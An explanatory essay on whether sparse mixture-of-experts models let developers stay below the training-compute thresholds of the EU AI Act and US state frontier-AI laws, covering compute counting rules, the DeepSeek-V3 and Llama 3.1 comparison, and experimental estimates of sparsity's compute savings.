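# Whether sparsity is a loophole in compute-based AI governance

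## Training compute, sparse models and the legal thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, which is one operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Lawmakers in the European Union and several US states use this total to decide which models need closer oversight. A developer has extra duties if training exceeds a compute threshold, which is 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in those states.

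Training compute is a practical measure for regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it roughly against the hardware, and it rises with a model's cost and, less reliably, its abilities. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) call it the best available proxy for a model's capabilities before deployment in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They acknowledge that more efficient algorithms keep weakening the link between compute and capabilities.

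A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A dense model uses all of its parameters on every piece of text, whereas a sparse model uses only some of them and so needs fewer training operations than a dense model of the same size. Some critics infer that a developer could build a very large sparse model and still stay below the legal compute threshold. Whether sparsity is a loophole depends partly on how these models work and partly on what the laws count.

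The similar abbreviation FLOPS usually stands for operations per second, a measure of chip speed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a think-tank comparison of the American and European rules, mistakenly describes the legal thresholds in those terms. The thresholds are total numbers of operations, so slow chips can reach them too if they run for long enough.

### What a mixture-of-experts layer does

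Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, each layer consists mainly of an attention part, which mixes in information from other tokens, followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward networks usually hold most of the model's parameters.

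Nearly all the sparse models in this debate are mixture-of-experts models. Their designers replace the single feed-forward network in a layer with many parallel ones, the experts, and add a small router. When a token arrives, the router multiplies the token's list of numbers by a learned table and so produces one score for each expert. The layer then runs only the few experts with the highest scores. It multiplies each expert's output by a weight derived from its score and adds the results together:

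output = g1 × E1(x) + g2 × E2(x) + … (chosen experts only)

Here x is the token's list of numbers, E1(x) is what the first chosen expert computes from it, and g1 is that expert's weight. The other experts stay idle for this token. The next token may go to different experts, and each such layer has its own router, so a page of text will exercise far more of the model than any single word does. (The word "expert" oversells the thing a little. Nobody assigns the experts their subjects, and the pattern of which tokens go where emerges during training.)

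A mixture-of-experts model therefore has two sizes. Its total parameters are all its learned numbers, including those in every expert. Its active parameters are the ones it uses to process one token, which are those in the attention parts, the routers and the chosen experts. If each layer uses 4 of its 64 experts per token, the active share is somewhat above one sixteenth, because every token also uses all the attention parameters.

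Erben and colleagues separately treat a finer-grained kind of sparsity, in which some Nvidia hardware can skip individual parameters that the developer has set to zero, in a fixed pattern of two out of every four. The dispute over thresholds is rarely about this kind, so "sparse model" below means a mixture-of-experts model.

### From parameters to operations

A simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

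C = 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses per token, and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 operations. The backward pass works out how to correct the model and takes about 4 operations per parameter. The computer calculates how a change in each parameter would alter the error, and it also carries the error signal back to the previous layer. Each of these steps takes about 2 operations per parameter.

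The formula leaves out the part of the attention calculation that grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, Erben and colleagues compared the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 with a more detailed one of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of only about 6 percent. They warn that the gap would widen if developers began to train mainly on very long texts.

For a sparse model, N has to be the active parameter count. A token never enters an idle expert, so that expert performs no forward operations for it. No error signal comes back through the expert either, so there are no backward operations, which would otherwise number 4 per parameter. The formula still counts the expert's work on other tokens, because the count for each token includes every expert that runs on it.

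Training a hypothetical sparse model with 100 billion total parameters, 10 billion of them active, on 10 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × 10^10 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^23, operations. A dense model with 100 billion parameters would take 6 × 10^24 on the same text, ten times as many. Both are below the 10^25 threshold, but the dense model would reach it after about 17 trillion tokens and the sparse one after about 167 trillion. The largest training set among the worked examples in the European Commission's guidance on counting training compute is 36 trillion tokens.

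The tenfold gap is only in the number of operations. It does not imply that the sparse model would be as capable as the other with a tenth of the operations.

### The thresholds and what they trigger

By late 2026 four enacted laws used lines of this kind, although the Illinois law does not take effect until January 2027.

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Revenue test | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
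| EU AI Act | more than 10^25 | none | notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | more than 10^26 | over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | all developers above the line: transparency report, incident reports; large ones also: published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | in force since January 2026 |
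| New York RAISE Act | more than 10^26 | over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | signed December 2025, since amended |
| Illinois SB 315 | more than 10^26 | over $500 million a year for the heavier duties | much as in California, plus a yearly independent audit | signed July 2026; effective January 2027, audits from January 2028 |

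The European threshold works as a presumption. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having "systemic risk" unless its provider can show that, exceptionally, it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. A much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps decide whether a model that can generate text, speech, images or video is general-purpose. Both of the invented models above would meet that test, so their providers would have to provide the ordinary documentation and a copyright policy, but would not have to do the systemic-risk work.

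In the United States, the number is part of the definition of a "frontier model". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue test for Illinois, California and New York. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, finds the three laws very similar in scope and substance apart from the audits in Illinois. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) dates those audits to 2028. The 10^26 figure goes back to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump later withdrew.

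The revenue test affects which duties a company has. In California, a company below the revenue threshold that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must still publish a transparency report when it releases the model. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Only a company above the revenue threshold must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

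These duties also apply to particular models. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer's safety framework to cover its frontier models, and encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold. So even a rich company that already has one model above 10^26 operations would gain something by keeping its next model below the threshold.

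All of these thresholds can change. The European Commission can change its threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and Erben and colleagues advised raising it to 10^26 because the current one would cover too many older models. Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The California Department of Technology must review the state's definition of a frontier model every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. It must consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell in advance if the law will apply and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

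### How developers must count

Under California's definition, the total includes compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. It covers integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer cannot shrink the count by switching to integer arithmetic. The definition contains no formula or margin of error and does not mention architecture.

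The European Commission went into far more detail in its guidelines of July 2025. The guidelines do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will enforce the Act according to them. Under the guidelines, providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including pre-training (the first and usually largest stage), fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute used to generate all 100.

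Providers need not count the compute used for safety tests and other evaluations, failed experiments, or the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that grade a model's answers. They may also leave out the training of a parent model whose outputs they use to teach a smaller one (distillation). This last exclusion could keep a great deal of compute out of the total, but it applies to dense and sparse models alike.

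Providers must make their estimate before the large pre-training run begins. If the figure is above 10^25, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, they must keep tracking the total, because any further training they do counts towards the same model, even after release. The estimate should be accurate to within 30 percent in the provider's best judgement, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may have used slightly more than 10^25.

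The Commission accepts two ways of calculating training compute. In one, a provider can use hardware data, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the average share of that speed they achieved. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with a billion parameters, trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed 50 percent utilisation, its training took about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. This is slightly more than for the invented sparse model above, which has a hundred times as many parameters in total.

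Alternatively, a provider can calculate training compute from the architecture by multiplying the number of training passes by the number of operations in one full pass. The Commission also offers the formula 6ND as a shortcut for this method, where N is the total number of parameters, but only for "some dense" large language models. Its annex on counting contains no rule for sparse models and does not mention mixture-of-experts designs.

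Still, the annex strongly implies that only active parameters count, because the architecture method is meant to estimate the operations performed and an idle expert performs none. A provider that put the total parameters of the invented sparse model into the shortcut would report 6 × 10^24 operations, ten times too many, and a check against the hardware records would expose the error. Erben and colleagues say explicitly that, for mixture-of-experts models, only operations that involve active parameters should count. Their study does not represent the Commission's position, but it is consistent with the annex on this point. The lower figure for a sparse model is therefore the correct count of the operations performed.

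A harder case arises when a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from existing models. If ten models each took 6 × 10^24 operations to train and a developer makes them the experts of one larger model, their training adds up to 6 × 10^25 operations, well above the European threshold. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, which leaves the new model below the threshold until further training pushes it over. They reason that the combination mostly draws on abilities the parts already have, though they concede that developers could use such a rule to hide operations, and suggest that regulators return to adding up the totals if this happens. The European Commission is stricter and says that a provider who combines existing weights or starts from them must count the compute used to train those weights, which on the natural reading means all ten models.

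The Commission says it prefers training compute because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in a single figure. That figure reflects all the parameters of a dense model but only the active parameters of a sparse one. A developer can therefore increase a sparse model's total parameters by adding experts to each layer, without using more of them per token, and barely change the compute counted under the law.

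## The argument that sparsity is a loophole

Critics can build a case against the thresholds on this gap between a sparse model's size and its counted compute. Written out in full, the case has five premises:

1. The law counts the operations that a developer performs in training.
2. A sparse model needs fewer of those operations than a dense model of equal capability.
3. A developer can therefore build a model with capabilities that lawmakers meant to cover while keeping its training below the threshold.
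4. The duties above the threshold cost enough to make this worth doing.
5. Nothing else in the law catches the model.

The premise about counting is a claim about the law, and it is the safest of the five because neither the EU's threshold nor California's refers to a model's size.

It follows from arithmetic that a sparse model needs fewer operations than a dense model of the same total size. But the dense model would normally be more capable, so the fair comparison is with a smaller dense model that performs as well as the sparse one. Only experiments can show how much smaller that model is. They yield a compute multiplier, the number of times more training compute a dense model needs to match a given sparse one. This multiplier is well below the ratio of total to active parameters, so critics who treat models of equal size as equally capable exaggerate how much compute sparsity saves.

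Even a large multiplier opens only a limited gap. Suppose that a certain capability takes X operations to reach with a dense model, that the multiplier is m, and that the threshold is T. A sparse model reaches the same capability with X/m operations. Sparsity makes a difference to its legal status only if X is above the threshold and X/m is not, which is to say roughly when

T < X < m × T

With a multiplier of 3, the gap at the European threshold covers capabilities that a dense model would need between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations to reach. At the American threshold, the range is 10^26 to 3 × 10^26. A developer who aims for capabilities above these ranges exceeds the threshold with either a sparse or a dense model.

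The third premise also depends on what lawmakers meant to cover. The EU Act targets "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model can meet it one year and fall well short two years later without changing.

Whether the duties cost enough to influence a design is an economic question that the formula for training compute cannot settle. The last premise is legal again. It is doubtful in the EU, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The criteria include the number of parameters, according to *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The premise is much stronger under the American state laws, where the compute threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so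 a model below 10^26 operations does not qualify.

### Concealment, avoidance and under-inclusion

"Loophole" can stand for quite different complaints, and they do not all need the same premises.

Sparsity does not conceal compute, because idle experts perform no operations that a developer could leave out of the legal count. Erben and colleagues point out that a count based on hardware use handles mixture-of-experts models without special adjustment. They also suggest that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, since the developer may have underreported it. A good sparse model might well attract such an inquiry, but if the developer had counted honestly, the hardware records would confirm the low figure.

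A developer can come closer to concealing compute by building a mixture-of-experts model from existing models and leaving the compute used to train them out of the total, but the same problem arises when a developer merges dense models.

Avoidance means choosing a design, within the law, in order to stay below a threshold. This version of the argument needs all five premises and a further one about the developer's motive. A developer that picks a sparse design because it is cheaper to run has not avoided the threshold, even if the model falls below it. Erben and colleagues warn that any legal definition of training compute creates incentives for "architectures that comply technically while circumventing the spirit of compute accounting".

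They also describe a risk for developers who try this. A company might plan a release around a technique that the current definition leaves out, and the regulator might then change the definition after training has begun. The company would have to take on duties it had not planned for or reconsider the release. This risk looks smaller with sparsity, because the regulator would have to start counting operations that nobody performed.

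A threshold is under-inclusive if it misses models that its purpose would cover, whatever the developer intended. This claim needs every premise except the one about cost. If a sparse model has the capabilities that worried lawmakers and no part of the law covers it, the threshold has missed it, even if its developer had never heard of the law. There may be nobody to blame, and the remedy is to fix the threshold.

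Defenders of compute thresholds sometimes address only deliberate evasion. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds* (not the European study of almost the same name), list resistance to circumvention among the advantages of the measure. They reason that a developer who cuts training compute will generally end up with a less capable and less risky model. They describe efficiency improvements as a gradual progression of techniques, not active circumvention. That may be a fair account of why developers adopt them, but a threshold can miss a capable model just as easily when nobody is trying to evade it. Heim and Koessler's reasoning also holds "for a given model architecture and training algorithm", and moving from a dense to a sparse design changes the architecture.

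### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

The standard illustration compares two models from 2024, the sparse DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek and the dense Llama 3.1 405B from Meta. Both are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. They are old by the standards of late 2026, but their developers published the figures needed for the estimate.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
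|---|---|---|
| Release | December 2024 | July 2024 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Training chips | 2,048 Nvidia H800 | 16,384 Nvidia H100 |
| Estimated training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Against the 10^25 threshold | below | above |
| Against the 10^26 threshold | below | below |

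The estimated number of training operations is 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) for Llama. DeepSeek-V3 therefore took less than a tenth of the operations, even though it has more parameters in total. The token counts are nearly equal, so almost all of the difference comes from the number of active parameters. DeepSeek could have trained V3 on about 45 trillion tokens before reaching 10^25 operations, whereas Llama passed that point after about 4 trillion.

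DeepSeek later built its reasoning model R1 on V3. Erben and colleagues estimate that post-training, the stage that follows pre-training, used roughly 20 percent of R1's compute. If the rest was V3's pre-training, R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations in total, still less than half of the European threshold.

On most public benchmarks of the time, DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as Llama or better, which is why people cite this pair. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of sparsity. Training a dense model with 37 billion parameters on the same text would also have taken 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and nobody would call that a loophole. V3, however, performed much better than one would expect of such a dense model. The idle experts explain part of the difference, and other things DeepSeek did differently may explain the rest.

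The two companies used different training data, and DeepSeek had five more months to learn from other people's work. It compressed the attention part of the model to save memory and trained the model to predict more than one token ahead. In post-training, it trained V3 partly on outputs from one of its own reasoning models. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit number format, which is faster and cheaper than the 16-bit formats that were usual at the time. The number format does not affect the legal count, because the European Commission tells providers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision.

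The pair is also poor evidence of avoidance. Both models came out before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission notes that providers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. DeepSeek may have known about the threshold when it designed V3, but it is impossible to tell from the numbers whether the threshold influenced the design.

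Under-inclusion is the more plausible reading, but only at the European threshold, since both models are below the American one. If two models of similar ability belong in the same legal category, the 10^25 threshold misclassifies one of them. That model could be Llama rather than DeepSeek-V3, since the presumption would cover neither under the 10^26 threshold that Erben and colleagues recommended to the Commission.

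### Who has made the argument

Most of the published work on loopholes in compute thresholds concerns ways of saving training compute other than sparsity. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine four: fine-tuning, reusing trained models (chiefly by distillation), expanding an existing model, and using more compute at inference, when the finished model runs. They estimate that reuse can cut training compute by up to about tenfold, that expansion can cut it by 20 to 76 percent, and that using a hundred to a thousand times more inference compute can make up for about a hundredfold less training compute. Sparsity is not among the four, which they present as illustrations, and they name others that deserve study, such as compression and scaffolding (software built around a model to extend what it can do).

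Sparsity is harder to address than the fine-tuning loophole that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, so the analogy between the two is limited. Suppose a developer has a model below the threshold, and training a better one from scratch would cross it. The developer could instead fine-tune the old model on general text, with enough compute to push the combined total over the threshold. A rule that ignored fine-tuning would miss the added compute. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting fine-tuning when it is substantial, which they set at more than 15 percent of the original training compute. They were writing about President Biden's executive order, which didn't make clear whether fine-tuning counted. California's present definition and the EU's guidelines both include it. Sparsity has no equally simple fix, because the count for a sparse model is already complete.

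Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an article for the law firm Fenwick, discusses a "mixture of agents", in which several complete language models read one another's answers before one of them replies. Despite the similar name, this is not a mixture-of-experts model. Researchers combined six openly available models this way and beat GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on an automated benchmark, although none of the six had taken 10^26 operations to train. Harned also considers a company that trains a large teacher model, never offers it in the EU, and uses it to produce a nearly equal student with fewer than 10^25 training operations. The article is cautious about whether this would work, because the EU can classify a model on grounds other than compute. The same caution applies to sparse models, which the EU could also classify on those grounds.

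Dean Ball, a policy writer who is sceptical of compute thresholds in general, describes a case of real concealment in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. A developer could hide the full scale of its training from the government by spreading it over many data centres. Ball also objects that the same capabilities keep taking less compute to reach. The example is GPT-4, described as a mixture-of-experts model with 1.8 trillion parameters, which models with only 8 billion parameters matched on key benchmarks 18 months later. The sparse model in that comparison is the one that used more compute. More recently, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses how thresholds erode and gives the similar examples of inference, distillation and fine-tuning.

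Mixture-of-experts models appear in two connected works from 2024, mainly as a measurement problem. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) is a policy paper from the research lab of Cohere, a company that develops language models. It describes mixture-of-experts models as combinations of independently trained experts, and says that adding up the training of all the experts might overstate the risk, while counting each one separately might understate it. Most large mixture-of-experts models do not fit this description, because their developers train the experts and the router together. Elsewhere the paper warns that thresholds may encourage developers to improve performance without using more compute, in order to stay below them. Together, these two points come close to the argument that sparsity is a loophole, but the paper does not connect them.

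The argument seems to be implied more often than stated. The closest published version is by Sara Hooker, who headed the same lab. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that vague rules for counting operations leave many easily exploited loopholes, and treats mixture-of-experts models as one of the unresolved cases. Hooker also argues that a new architecture can change the relation between compute and performance so much that any fixed threshold becomes irrelevant. Even this paper does not state the five premises together or estimate how large a gap sparsity would open.

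### Counting total parameters

Hooker asks whether the legal total should include the compute for every expert or only for those active when the model runs. Hooker recommends including all the operations, since the model's performance depends on all its experts. This recommendation has two possible readings.

It may mean all the operations the developer performed to train any of the experts. In that case the usual formula already does what Hooker wants, since it counts each expert's operations on every token that reaches that expert.

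The other reading is that regulators should count compute as though every expert had processed every token, using total parameters in the formula. The figure for DeepSeek-V3 would then be 6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 6 × 10^25. That is 18 times the actual compute and well over the European threshold, but below the American one.

Counting total parameters has some merit. Experts that are inactive for one token hold knowledge that the model uses for others, so the active parameters alone understate what it has stored. Total parameters also determine how much memory the model needs. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, more than eight Nvidia H100s with 80 gigabytes each can hold. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can count the parameters, but outsiders have to trust the developer's figure for the number of training tokens. Developers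 also could no longer add experts to a model without raising its score.

But most of the 6 × 10^25 operations never took place. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, about 989 trillion operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation, DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s could perform 3.3 × 10^24 operations in about 47 days. They would need about 850 days to perform 6 × 10^25, and well over a year even if 8-bit arithmetic doubled their speed. Erben and colleagues say that leading training runs usually last two to four months. A regulator who adopted the 6 × 10^25 figure could no longer check it against hardware records.

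The higher figure is also a bad guide to capability. It gives DeepSeek-V3 about 1.6 times Llama's score, which treats the sparse model as being as capable as a dense one with 671 billion parameters trained on the same text. That assumption is generous, because the extra experts seem to help more with stored knowledge than with reasoning. Developers could also design around the new rule. For example, they could run each layer twice on every token, which roughly doubles the operations without adding parameters, and the formula would count only about half of them.

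The wording of the laws is another obstacle, because a threshold for computation used in training does not naturally include computation that the developer did not use. Regulators would probably need new legislation rather than just new guidance. The EU Act already gives total parameters a smaller role as one of the criteria for designation, so the Commission can consider a model's size without treating it as a number of operations.

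A more targeted fix would adjust the compute count for the saving from sparsity. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend something similar for reused models, drawing on the idea of "adjusted compute" from Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch AI. Adjusted compute is the amount a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without reusing an earlier model. For a sparse model, the equivalent would be the number of operations performed times the compute multiplier. DeepSeek-V3 would then cross the European threshold of 10^25 operations with any multiplier above about 3, because its training took about 3.3 × 10^24.

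California considered a rule of this kind. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a May 2024 draft of Senate Bill 1047 covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That draft could have covered an efficient sparse model trained with far fewer operations. The legislature replaced this wording with a test based on compute and cost, and the governor then vetoed the bill.

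Either approach would make the law harder to apply. A developer can count operations before training starts, but has to guess how well the model will perform. A regulator using multipliers would need a defensible one for each degree of sparsity, measured against an agreed dense design. Pistillo and Villalobos admit that the savings they cite for other techniques come from experiments that were not designed to measure them.

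## How much training compute sparsity saves

The second premise of the argument is that a sparse model needs fewer training operations than an equally capable dense one. Experiments support this well, but published estimates of the saving range from a compute multiplier of about 2.5 to one of more than 10, partly because researchers have compared different things.

### What a multiplier compares

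Researchers usually judge equal capability by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token on average. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, a study by the Ling team at the Chinese company Ant Group, define the multiplier (their term is "efficiency leverage") as

m = C_dense / C_sparse, at equal loss

where C is the training compute of each design. Each design should be at its best for its budget, with a good balance of model size and training data and well-chosen training settings. Some papers give a percentage instead. A saving of 40 percent leaves 60 percent of the operations, so it corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.7.

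Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. If loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, which is typical, lowering a loss of 2 by 0.01 takes about 10 percent more compute, and lowering it by 0.1 takes nearly three times the original compute.

Whether sparsity's advantage grows or shrinks with model size can depend on the choice of dense baseline. In an early study, Clark and colleagues (2022) trained models of different sizes on a fixed dataset and concluded that sparse models are more efficient only up to a certain size. Tian and colleagues think the fixed dataset was unfair to sparse models, which do best with fewer active parameters and more text than dense models on the same compute budget. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) quantify this difference in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*. Under their fitted formula,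 the best dense model for 10^22 operations has 18.8 billion parameters and 89 billion training tokens, while the best sparse model with 32 experts per layer has 12.2 billion active parameters and 137 billion tokens.

The compute multiplier also depends on the experimental set-up. Tian and colleagues usually found multipliers below 10, whereas an earlier study of fine-grained experts had reported more than 10. They attribute the difference to that study's sparser design, its larger experts, and its use of the same training settings at every budget. At the low end, they cite DeepSeekMoE, which uses 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters and performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion. The dense model uses 2.5 times as many parameters, which equals the compute multiplier only if both models were trained on the same amount of text.

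### The evidence for a sevenfold saving

Tian and colleagues trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. In their main experiment, they held the operations per token constant and varied the total number of experts from 2 to 256, with budgets between 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 operations. At every budget, the sparsest model, which used 0.8 percent of its experts per token, had the lowest loss. They fitted a formula to these and similar runs, and it predicted a multiplier of just over 7 for a well-designed sparse model at 10^22 operations.

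They then tested the prediction on a larger pair of models. The sparse model, Ling-mini-beta, had 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active. Each of its sparse layers had 384 experts, of which the router chose 12 per token, plus one expert that was always on. The dense model had 6.1 billion parameters. Both trained on the same trillion tokens, which works out to about 5 × 10^21 operations for the sparse model and 3.7 × 10^22 for the dense one.

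The two models performed almost equally well, with the sparse model averaging 45.5 on a large set of benchmarks and the dense model 44.0. The paper is inconsistent about which had the lower final loss, but it gives the gap as about 0.01. At the rate assumed above, that would change the multiplier by only about a tenth.

This is good evidence for a multiplier of around 7, with some qualifications. The two models were trained on equal data, and neither made the best use of its compute budget. The team's own rule for dense models implies that 3.7 × 10^22 operations would have produced a better model if spent on a larger one trained on about 330 billion tokens. The sparse model was also trained on much more data than was optimal for its budget, so comparing the best dense model with the best sparse model could give a higher or lower multiplier. Developers do often train past the optimal point,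 though, to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Scale is a larger worry, because even the dense run used only about 1/270 of the compute set as the European threshold.

Other controlled studies also found that sparsity saves training compute. *Parameters vs FLOPs*, a 2025 Apple study by Abnar, Shah and colleagues, found that with training compute fixed, loss kept falling as models became sparser, provided total parameters could grow. When the researchers held total parameters fixed, sparsity beyond an optimal level made models worse. Ludziejewski and colleagues, who trained more than 280 models, found that sparse models with two or four experts beat a dense model with the same total parameters (1.1 billion) and the same training compute. The sparse models could train on more text because they used fewer operations per token.

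A comparison of two larger models suggests something similar, but without the controls. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a sparse model with 36 billion parameters, 4 billion of them active, that scores within a few points of a dense 32-billion-parameter model on every benchmark reported. If both had trained on the same text in the same way, the sparse model would have used about an eighth of the operations for slightly lower scores. But the comparison was not designed to equalize training compute per parameter, and the scores alone are not enough to calculate how much compute sparsity saves.

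### Diminishing returns

The formula from Tian and colleagues also describes how the saving levels off. At 10^22 operations, with experts of about the best size, it reduces to

m = (A + 0.0163)^−0.649

where A is the share of experts that the model uses per token. It gives these values:

| Experts used per token | Multiplier over a dense model | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| all | 1.0 | |
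| 1 in 2 | 1.5 | 55% |
| 1 in 4 | 2.4 | 54% |
| 1 in 8 | 3.6 | 51% |
| 1 in 16 | 5.2 | 46% |
| 1 in 32 | 7.2 | 39% |
| 1 in 64 | 9.4 | 30% |
| 1 in 128 | 11.2 | 20% |

Once A is small, the constant 0.0163 dominates the sum and further cuts in A make little difference. The multiplier in this formula never exceeds about 14.5 at that budget, however many experts a developer adds. Each row also requires more memory than the last, because the developer has to store twice as many experts to halve the share in use.

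The savings may level off because adding experts, while still using the same number per token, gives each expert less data to learn from and doesn't increase the computation on each token. In a model that uses 1 expert in 128, each expert trains on less than 1 percent of the tokens on average.

*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives smaller figures. In small-scale experiments, a design that used 1 expert in 48 reached the same loss with 1.69 times fewer operations than a design using 1 in 8, 1.39 times fewer than one using 1 in 16, and 1.15 times fewer than one using 1 in 32. All of these designs are sparse, so the figures don't measure savings over a dense model. For the step from 1 in 8 to 1 in 48, the Ling formula predicts a saving of 2 to 2.2 times at the scale of Moonshot's experiments. The two teams used different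 data and training methods, and their careful experiments disagree enough that neither figure can be trusted to the first decimal place.

Moonshot stopped at 1 in 48 because greater sparsity complicates the computing infrastructure. The chips have to hold all the experts in memory and send tokens to one another. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated the best number of experts under memory limits. For a training budget of 10^24 operations, they recommend 16 experts if the model has to fit on a server with eight Nvidia H100s, and a dense model if it has to fit on a single H100.

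Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) show in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, a study from Amazon, that the best level of sparsity depends on whether compute is measured in operations or in hardware time. When they counted only operations, the best design was always the sparsest in the range they had tested, with 1.5 percent of its parameters active. They then fixed the hardware and time at four servers of Nvidia B200 chips for five days. Very sparse models use such hardware less efficiently, and with less than 4 percent of the parameters active, the servers could no longer perform the planned number of operations in that time. The best design for the hardware was less sparse and had a lower predicted loss.

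A developer that wanted only to minimise the training compute counted under the law would therefore choose a sparser model than one that wanted to get the most from its chips. The extra sparsity would require more chip time or reduce the model's quality. Regulators who suspect avoidance could look for unusually sparse designs, although a developer might have other reasons for choosing one.

### Whether the multiplier grows with scale

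All of these experiments used far less compute than the legal thresholds, so applying their results to frontier models requires extrapolation. Tian and colleagues found that the multiplier rises with compute. If their formula still held at 10^25 operations, a thousand times the compute used in the table above, a model using 1 expert in 32 would have a multiplier of about 14 instead of 7.

Other work points to slower growth or none. Abnar and colleagues saw no significant change in the benefit of sparsity across the budgets they tested. Sarkar and colleagues fitted a formula with a penalty for sparsity that remains however large the model and training set become. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) frames the issue as whether adding experts changes the constants of a scaling law or its exponents. Changing only the constants would leave the multiplier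 the same at every budget, while changing the exponents would make it grow or shrink without limit as the budget increases.

The best level of sparsity may also rise with model size. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), based on 446 experiments at the Chinese company Tencent, found that the best active share of parameters falls as total parameters increase. A developer might therefore gain more from sparsity at larger scale even if the multiplier for each design stayed constant. On current evidence, a multiplier of 3 is a cautious estimate for a large sparse model and 7 is a reasonable one. A multiplier of 14 is possible but depends on a long extrapolation.

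### Facts and reasoning

A single multiplier also hides how the savings differ between abilities. Idle experts add storage but no computation per token, so they should help more with recalling facts than with multi-step reasoning. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) reports this finding in its subtitle, "Experts improve memorization more than reasoning".

Abnar and colleagues compared models that had the same loss but different sparsity. Sparsity made no difference on tests of world knowledge, common sense and language understanding, but the sparser models did worse on reading comprehension. The researchers suspect that these models used too little computation per token, but say this hypothesis needs more testing.

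The Ling pair offers some support for this pattern. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult, mostly reasoning tasks, the sparse model scored 35.7 and the dense one 48.0. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the sparse model scored 53.1 and the dense one 51.1. But the sparse model also scored higher on competition-style mathematics (29.8 to 23.7) and multi-step logic (61.3 to 55.6), and lower on a common-sense test. The pattern is worth taking seriously, but the results do not divide cleanly between knowledge and reasoning.

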